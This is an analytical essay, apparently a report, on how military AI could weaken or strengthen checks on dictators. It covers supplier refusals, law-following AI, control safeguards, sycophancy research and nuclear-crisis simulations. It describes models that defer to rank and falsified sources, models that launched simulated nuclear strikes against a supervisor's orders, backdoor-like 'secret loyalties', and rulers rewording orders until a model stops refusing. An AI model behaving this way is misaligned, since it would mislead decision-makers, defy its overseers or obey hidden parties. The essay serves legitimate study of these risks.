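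Part of Lindsay's argument is out of date. He wrote that AI automated only prediction and that more general systems were still science fiction. By August 2026, according to War on the Rocks, AI agents succeeded about half the time on tasks that take human experts more than 16 hours. The same article reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. This unevenness supports Lindsay's concern about surprises. His points about scarce data and disputed aims also still hold, because more capable models do not make wars more frequent or make governments agree on their aims.

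Some of the jobs that Lindsay expects machines to take first have helped people restrain rulers. The Russian officers who told Nicholas II that he could not mobilise only part of his army relied on their knowledge of railways and reservists. A planning system that could produce a new timetable overnight would have given him the limited mobilisation he wanted. Lindsay also thinks AI will suit censorship, surveillance and internal security especially well in authoritarian states. Such tools would make it harder for insiders to discover who else wanted to remove the ruler.

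In *AI, Automation, and War*, the sociologist King (2025) argues that AI will not replace commanders. He found that over the previous decade armed forces had used it mainly to process data, so that they could understand the battlefield better. His evidence is good for that period, but it predates the AI agents of 2026. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) expects more general AI to make war move faster than humans can think, which would make a clear statement of the commander's intent decisive. War on the Rocks recommends organising AI agents as subordinates under human commanders, who would be responsible for the risk.

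Lacey and War on the Rocks differ from King on how much AI will do, but both still call for a commander at the top. That commander could be a dictator. Even if King is right that commanders will remain, the subordinates who might have resisted them could disappear.

King also found that armed forces were bringing civilian technologists into their headquarters, and he expects a powerful "military-tech complex" to result. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) explains why governments struggle to manage such experts. A state needs private companies' expertise, but strict control makes that expertise less useful, and loose control lets companies neglect what the state wants or build what it does not want. In the paper's account, the United States worked alongside companies in the 1990s, then regulated them lightly, then built up its own capacity,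 and turned to strict regulation in the early 2020s, but each approach left officials dissatisfied.

Johansen and Kruck expect the same trade-off in other advanced democracies, and it may be sharper in dictatorships. A dictator can threaten engineers in ways that a democratic government cannot, but Egorov and Sonin's model suggests that he also has more reason to fear capable ones. An engineer who understands the army's software well enough to improve it may also be able to turn it against him.

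### Engineers, suppliers and maintainers

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest example so far of a supplier refusing a military customer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, the company's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not remove its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws in response.

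A federal judge in California ruled one of these designations unlawful in August 2026. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, allowing the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using it in defence work, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions but ruled that this did not matter.

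Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

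Anthropic denied the Pentagon something it wanted, but nobody has shown that the refusal stopped a military operation. In March, after the dispute became public, American forces were still using Claude to support their bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Post described the model as "deeply embedded" in military systems. Such a supplier is harder to replace overnight than a general, but a military can keep using what it already has while it looks for another.

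Anthropic could also take the government to court, and it won one of its two cases. A company in a dictatorship could not count on the courts. Foreign suppliers are safer from a dictator's police but may have no leverage over him. According to cep, Russia's armed forces currently depend on foreign civilian models with published weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run such a model without the developer's help. An article in War on the Rocks recommends that American units control their own models too. That would keep the models available when communications fail, but it would also deprive suppliers of a way to refuse.

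Engineers would have to object much earlier than officers do. Xu Qinxian knew that his superiors wanted armed troops sent to Beijing, and when. An engineer who writes targeting software may not know whether anyone will use it, or against which country. An engineer who refuses is more like a planner who never prepares an option. The refusal can deprive a ruler of a capability for years, but once the software works, the ruler no longer needs the engineer's consent.

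Engineers could gain a different kind of power by hiding instructions in a system. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call these secret loyalties. A military robot might pass every test and later obey someone other than the ruler. Fear of this could make a dictator cautious about automation, or lead him to put his engineers under the kind of surveillance he once reserved for generals. He might eventually replace many of the engineers with AI agents as well, since programming is among the tasks these agents do best.

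Maintainers may be harder to do without. Drones need fuel or batteries, ammunition, spare parts and working communications, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledged that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every physical task. How much maintainers could restrain a ruler depends on how long he needs the drones. A strike by maintenance crews could cripple a long war but would hardly affect a surprise attack. If 4 percent of the working drones broke down each day and nobody repaired them, 92 percent of the force would still work after two days, about as long as Iraq took to overrun Kuwait, but only 29 percent would after 30 days.

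### Machines that refuse

Developers could also build refusal into the machines. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns of "AI henchmen", which are loyal to the person they serve and have no built-in commitment to the law. It uses an example from a dissent by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in which a president orders Seal Team Six, an elite navy unit, to assassinate a political rival. Human members of the unit would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. Nobody can meaningfully punish an AI system, so the threat of prosecution would not restrain it.

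In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI systems doing high-stakes government work should refuse to break a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law. The law would give these systems duties but not rights. The US Congress could make funding conditional on evidence that the systems refuse illegal orders. The paper argues that current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so programmers no longer need to translate laws into computer code first, as earlier legal scholars often assumed. O'Keefe and colleagues do not think AI agents will follow the law by default, and they leave open which laws should apply and how an agent should act when the law is unclear.

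In a dictatorship, the effect of law-following AI would depend on whom the law empowers. In Italy in July 1943, law-following soldiers would have helped remove Mussolini, because the king had the legal power to dismiss him. In Germany after August 1934, they would have protected Hitler, because nobody could legally dismiss him. A ruler who writes the laws can make most of his orders legal.

Many of the officers who opposed their rulers objected on military rather than legal grounds. The German generals in the autumn of 1939 thought an attack would fail, and Ogarkov thought the force was too small for Afghanistan. A machine that refused only illegal orders would have carried out both operations if it considered them lawful. But a machine bound by the laws of war might sometimes have behaved better than the officers did. Halder's staff drafted the order to execute captured commissars, which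 such a machine should have refused to write.

Giving machines wider grounds for refusal would also be a problem, because a system that could reject a war as reckless would be making national policy, and it might be wrong. In the American dispute, the appeals court treated Anthropic's ability to build restrictions into Claude as a risk to the Pentagon, whatever the company's motives. A dictator would probably take the same view, and he could make his suppliers remove any restriction he disliked.

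A ruler could also test different wordings of an order on a machine, which he could not safely do with a general. Suppose a model refuses an illegal order 95 percent of the time, and the result for each wording is independent. If the ruler's staff try 50 wordings in private, the model has about a 92 percent chance of accepting at least one. A human officer would remember the earlier attempts and might warn his colleagues. A machine's refusal is therefore a much stronger check on the ruler if it leaves a record that someone outside his control can see.

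Machines may also disobey orders by starting or escalating a war. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. In a 2024 study, all five models tested tended to escalate. In a 2025 study of twelve more recent models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These studies used simulations and models that have since been replaced, so they do not show how a current military system would behave. They are still a reason not to assume that a machine with some independence would restrain a ruler.

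### One model in many posts

An army might use copies of one model in thousands of posts. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture" and warn that it removes the variety of thinking that lets people notice what a shared model misses. Refusal would no longer depend on officers coordinating, as it did in 1939, when the German generals waited for one another and none acted. If the model rejected an order, the whole force would stop at once. But whoever controlled its training could also remove that refusal from every copy.

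Forethought recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers makes it harder for one supplier or hacker to take over the whole force, but the effect on a ruler depends on how the army divides the work among the models. Suppose each model, independently of the others, refuses an illegal order 80 percent of the time and a lawful one 2 percent of the time.

| Arrangement | Illegal order gets through | Lawful order wrongly blocked |
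|---|---|---|
| One model in every post | 20% | 2% |
| Three models, and any one can carry out the order | 49% | Less than 0.001% |
| Three models, and the order needs all of them | 0.8% | 5.9% |

If the ruler can send an illegal order to whichever model will carry it out, buying models from three suppliers more than doubles the chance that the order succeeds. Using several suppliers restrains him only if each model controls something the operation needs. That arrangement also blocks more lawful orders, which could be disastrous if the country were under attack.

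Torges examines the same problem using the history of nuclear weapons, which also put enormous force under the control of very few people. He identifies three kinds of safeguards that nuclear states developed and suggests adapting them to military AI.

| Safeguard | What it does | Why a ruler would accept or resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Makes sure that the force obeys only genuine orders, for example through cryptographic authentication | Accepts it, because it stops hackers and rebels from giving orders in his name |
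| Containment | Limits how much of the force one compromised post can control | Accepts it below his own level, because no general or faulty system can take the whole army |
| Soundness of command | Checks the orders themselves, by requiring a second person's agreement or allowing refusal on narrow grounds such as legality | Resists it, because it limits him |

Integrity and containment could leave a dictator stronger than before, because they would protect him from foreign hackers, disloyal officers and software faults while still letting all his genuine orders through. Only soundness of command would replace the restraint that human officers sometimes provided, and Torges points out that the commander usually has to agree to it.

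A ruler like Saddam Hussein would have had no reason to agree to a second key held by someone else. A ruler whose colleagues could still remove him, as Brezhnev's could, might have to accept one. His colleagues would have to demand it before automation went very far, because their threat to remove him depends on soldiers who might follow them.

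## What automated staff work would do to advice

A rule that a second person must approve an order to attack takes effect late, when the ruler has usually made up his mind. Staff officers can influence him weeks earlier, when they tell him what his army can do and how the enemy is likely to respond. Decision-support systems could take over much of that work. Software has no career or family to protect, so it could report bad news that a frightened officer would hide. But people train it and supply its data, and its assessments may repeat their false reports or simply match the ruler's views.

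### Candid software and false reports

Suppose a ruler has 100 brigades, and on average 60 percent of a brigade's equipment works. Every commander adds 20 points to the figure he reports because he is afraid. Honest mistakes also push each report up or down by about 10 points. Software that averages all 100 reports reduces the error from honest mistakes to about 1 point, because they mostly cancel out, but the 20-point exaggeration remains. The ruler reads that 80 percent of his equipment works, give or take a point. An experienced staff officer with ten of the reports would have a less precise figure, but he might know that commanders exaggerate.

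The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* raised this concern about China in March 2025. It argued that officers filter intelligence to suit Xi Jinping, and that planning software trained on the filtered intelligence could lead China to overestimate its chances in a war over Taiwan.

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, separates tools that read readiness reports, logistics data and personnel records from tools that mostly read sensors, such as those that track submarines. Frightened officers can distort the records much more easily than the sensor data. Software with access to both could also check one against the other. For example, it could point out the contradiction if a commander reports a month of tank exercises but satellite pictures show that the tanks never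 left their sheds.

Automated staff work could change the choice that Jost thinks insecure rulers face between good advice and safety from their own officials. A system that read every agency's files could partly check their claims against one another without bringing together officials who might unite against the ruler. The ruler would be better informed but no more constrained. However, the files might get worse over time, because diplomats and analysts have less reason to look for awkward facts if nobody asks them to defend what they write.

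### What China's army has asked companies to build

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for systems that would read news, social media and business data to predict unrest or political tension. At least one was for software to help operational commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events". Another described a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

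Many of the requests had small budgets, and deadlines were often three to six months away, which suggests that the army was experimenting. The documents do not show whether the products worked or whether the army adopted them, and they leave out classified projects. The researchers did not count requests by purpose because many were vague or covered several tasks.

The requests do show that some of the data would come from outside the army's reporting chain. Chinese commanders' fear of Xi does not distort Taiwanese news or American business data. But Xi would learn little from such sources about the condition of his own forces, which is what Deng did not understand until shortly before he invaded Vietnam.

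Probasco and colleagues report that the Chinese army sees decision support as a way to compensate for weak judgment and skill in its officer corps. Nouwens (2025) raises the issue of loyalty in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Asian Research. If corruption continues among senior officers, Nouwens writes, the leadership "could seek" AI-enabled command as a way to overcome potential disloyalty. But Nouwens thinks such command systems are still distant, because the army lacks trustworthy data and skilled people and worries about bias, reliability and political risk.

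How much officers can still constrain a dictator after staff work is automated depends partly on why it was automated. Software meant to help unskilled officers can improve their decisions while leaving them in their posts, but software meant to guard against disloyal officers has to take decisions away from them.

China's interest in automating command is much older than its present distrust of its generals. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) traces it to a pilot project that Prime Minister Zhou Enlai set up in the missile force in 1973, which the Central Military Commission extended to the rest of the armed forces in 1978. On 30 July 2026 Xi told a Politburo study session that the army should "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). The purge cannot be the reason the programme began, though it may have made the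 work more urgent.

### Human commanders in the army's newspaper

Lim, a professor of international relations, studied how the army writes about AI and command in the People's Liberation Army Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Lim searched the full text of more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 by keyword and found about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. Lim then used combinations of keywords and nearby phrases to find articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or the responsibility for it.

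| Articles in the newspaper | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, "intelligentised" warfare or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Link AI to command | – | – | Roughly 3 times |
| Assert the human commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |

The assertions of human authority grew faster than coverage of AI, from 4.7 percent of AI articles to 6.1 percent. But many AI articles are on topics unrelated to command, so the articles linking AI to command are a fairer comparison. Measured against those, the assertions grew only slightly faster, if at all. Had the newspaper printed 51 such articles in 2018 instead of 45, the increase would have been exactly threefold. The army kept repeating the principle as it wrote more about AI, but these counts are weak evidence that it became more worried about losing human command.

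Lim acknowledges that the method has limits. An article that mentions a phrase such as "human-in-the-loop" only in passing can still be counted. The newspaper publishes only what officials approve, so the articles show what the army is willing to state publicly, not what officers think. Most of them defend human command on operational grounds, arguing that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Lim suggests that this argument may also protect the standing of professional officers. But it does so only if the commander is an officer, because a human would still be in command if Xi made every important decision himself.

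Lim also looked for discussion of false reporting. About 340 articles linked AI to data quality, with the yearly number rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. Others condemned fabricated data, and disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Yet Lim found no article suggesting that officers frightened by the purge might corrupt the data that military AI depends on. Perhaps nobody had made the connection, or perhaps no editor could print it because it would blame Xi, but either way the army cannot use its own newspaper to discuss a remedy.

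Lim infers from the purge and the investment in AI that Xi hopes machines will make up for commanders he distrusts. The article counts do not show this and, if anything, show the army publicly rejecting the idea that machines could replace commanders. The inference rests mainly on timing, since Xi removed experienced officers and left their seats empty while the army was buying decision-support software. The empty seats fit the inference, but Xi may also be waiting until the 2027 congress to fill them. Armies that have not purged their generals, including the American one, are buying similar software. A document in which Xi linked the two policies would be much better evidence, as would a system that sent him assessments without going through the Joint Staff Department.

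### Would the software flatter the ruler?

In June 2026 an article in the same newspaper warned of AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. According to Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the article called it a "severe threat" that could distort assessments, leave out alternatives and confirm choices commanders had already made. It blamed how developers train models, including their use of human feedback.

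Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. People tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs. In a dictatorship, some of the people giving this feedback would also have careers to protect. If the ruler's office complained about gloomy forecasts, the same fear that silences staff officers could lead engineers to retrain the system until it produced fewer of them, even if they were accurate.

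Several experiments have measured how readily models defer to people. *PARROT* (2025) summarises a study called ELEPHANT, which put 10,404 queries to 11 models and found that they affirmed users far more than humans did when giving advice. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested whether a person's rank affects how much models defer. It gave three small models multiple-choice questions for American medical licensing, with a hint that someone in a stated role favoured a particular wrong answer. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, accuracy fell to between 15 and 34 percent when the hint was attributed to a board-certified physician. The same hint attributed to a first-year medical student had almost no effect. In one case, a model reasoned correctly about a patient's condition but then chose the physician's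 answer, which contradicted its reasoning.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a claim of expertise made little difference by itself to whether models deferred to a user's opinion. Models gave way more when the opinion was in the first person than in the third. A ruler might therefore get the same deference as any other user who writes "I think", although the result above suggests that software might defer to him most because he outranks everyone.

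Models can also defer to a document. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note saying that a "verified source" gave a wrong answer. In seven models, the note overturned 45 to 88 percent of previously correct answers. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not become more likely to give the wrong answer. In most models, a user who claimed to be an expert had less influence than the verified source.

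Kumar and Chopra then altered the internal activity of three models while they answered. Suppressing the pattern linked to the source's endorsement cut agreement with a wrong source by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points. Suppressing the pattern linked to a user's endorsement had a much smaller effect on that agreement. A developer could therefore stop a model from flattering the ruler but still leave it likely to accept a falsified readiness report with an official stamp.

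Having several AI agents check one another may not help if the army gives them ranks. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) paired identical copies of a small model and described one as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee. The rates at which they deferred to each other differed by 35 percentage points, a gap that did not appear when both had equal status. Real differences in ability had a larger effect. When a weaker model was paired with a stronger one and given equal status, it deferred 34 points more often than models of equal ability did.

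None of these experiments resembles a staff preparing for war. Most of them used short questions with known answers and applied pressure in a single sentence. An assessment of an invasion takes weeks and draws on many conflicting documents, which might make it harder for a model to ignore the evidence against the ruler's view. But nobody knows the right answer in advance, so flattery would also be harder to detect. The experiments are good evidence that an adviser with no career to protect can still defer to rank and official labels, but they are a poor guide to how often a military system would do so.

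The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* presents the researcher Jonathan Kwik's proposals for dealing with sycophantic military assistants, which combine better design with better training for their users. Training seems to help with automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without checking it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to this bias. The study calls for similar tests on mid-career and senior officers, who may behave differently. If the result holds for them, a ruler who replaces his staff with software will have to judge its advice without the people best prepared to question it.

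### Advice in simulated crises

Flattery is a danger when the ruler already wants a war, but a model might also recommend force to a ruler who is undecided. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position.

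Deadlines sharply changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

The models in Payne's games played leaders who wanted to win, whereas an adviser can recommend a concession without having to make it. The effect of deadlines still matters for advice, because an aide who tells a system that the ruler must act by Friday may get a more aggressive plan than an aide who leaves the date open.

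*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing advice. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and eight models recommended a course of action for a named state. The researchers varied the state and the wording and put each version to every model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model recommended using the weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers.

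The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model recommended both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option at least once. An aide who wants war can keep asking such a system until it gives the recommendation he wants to show the ruler. If it proposes a nuclear threat one time in five, an aide who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one such answer.

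The advice also depended on which country received it. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of recommendations to North Korea, 20 percent to Pakistan and 10 percent to the United States. France ranked with Russia, and China came just below Britain, so the models were not simply treating dictatorships as more warlike than democracies. Some of the differences may reflect real strategy. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The nuclear share rose by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models when added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike.

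Jensen and colleagues did not put the scenarios to human experts, so their results cannot show whether a staff of officers would have been more cautious. The models also had to choose from a fixed list and could not ask for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19 percent of the time. The alternatives the models proposed usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, much as a human staff might. Newer models, or a system connected to an army's own documents, may answer differently.

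### When fewer people see the plan

Even if software gave perfectly candid advice, it would replace people who could disrupt a war as well as advise on it. Suppose 200 officers and officials help to plan a war, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of doing something that could disrupt it, such as alerting a minister, leaking the plan or resigning in public. The chance that at least one will do so is 87 percent. If ten people and a decision-support system can do the same work, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The difference could be smaller because real officials influence one another, or larger because the ruler would keep the ten he trusted most.

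Leaks have sometimes failed even when many people knew the plan. Hans Oster, a German intelligence officer who had plotted against Hitler in 1938, repeatedly told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin when Hitler intended to attack in the west. Hitler kept postponing the offensive, and by the time it came, the Dutch high command had largely stopped believing the warnings. Still, Oster was able to give them because he learned the dates through his work.

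A resignation can also warn other people that something is wrong, which is why Hitler asked Beck to keep his resignation secret. But if an automated system's forecasts displease the ruler, his staff can replace it with another version, and ministers who never saw the forecasts will not know that anything has changed.

Automated planning could also let a dictator keep a plan secret with less harm to his army's preparation. Putin could have hidden his plan in February 2022 and still had his units better prepared if a system had written detailed orders for each of them in secret. It could not have fully prepared them in secret, because units also have to rehearse, move and stock supplies, and their commanders notice when they do.

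Other software could make it harder for the remaining insiders to talk to each other. Probasco and colleagues found a Chinese request for a system that would monitor mobile phones and score "personnel" by the risky websites they had registered on. It is unclear whether the system was meant for soldiers or other people. An officer who knows his phone is being used to give him a risk score will think carefully before sounding out a colleague about a plan he dislikes.

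In the longer term, fewer officers may know enough to object. A general who has never planned a river crossing will struggle to explain why the machine's plan for one will fail. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders develop judgment by repeatedly making decisions under uncertainty, and that they lose this practice when they defer to software. They cite research in which people in high-stakes operations accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when these were wrong.

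A small staff also poses a risk to the ruler because each member may see more. Most officers in a large staff see only their part of a plan, but the technicians who run a central system may be able to see all of it, along with every question the ruler has asked. One of them could copy in minutes what Oster had to piece together over months. The ruler can restrict access and watch the technicians closely, but he cannot easily run the system without them.

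Colleagues who can still bargain with a ruler could demand that the system send its assessments to all of them at once. If they all receive a forecast of defeat, and each knows the others have it, they could turn against a war together, as the Soviet Politburo did in March 1979 after bad news from Afghanistan. A ruler who controls the system alone can make sure that only he reads its assessments.
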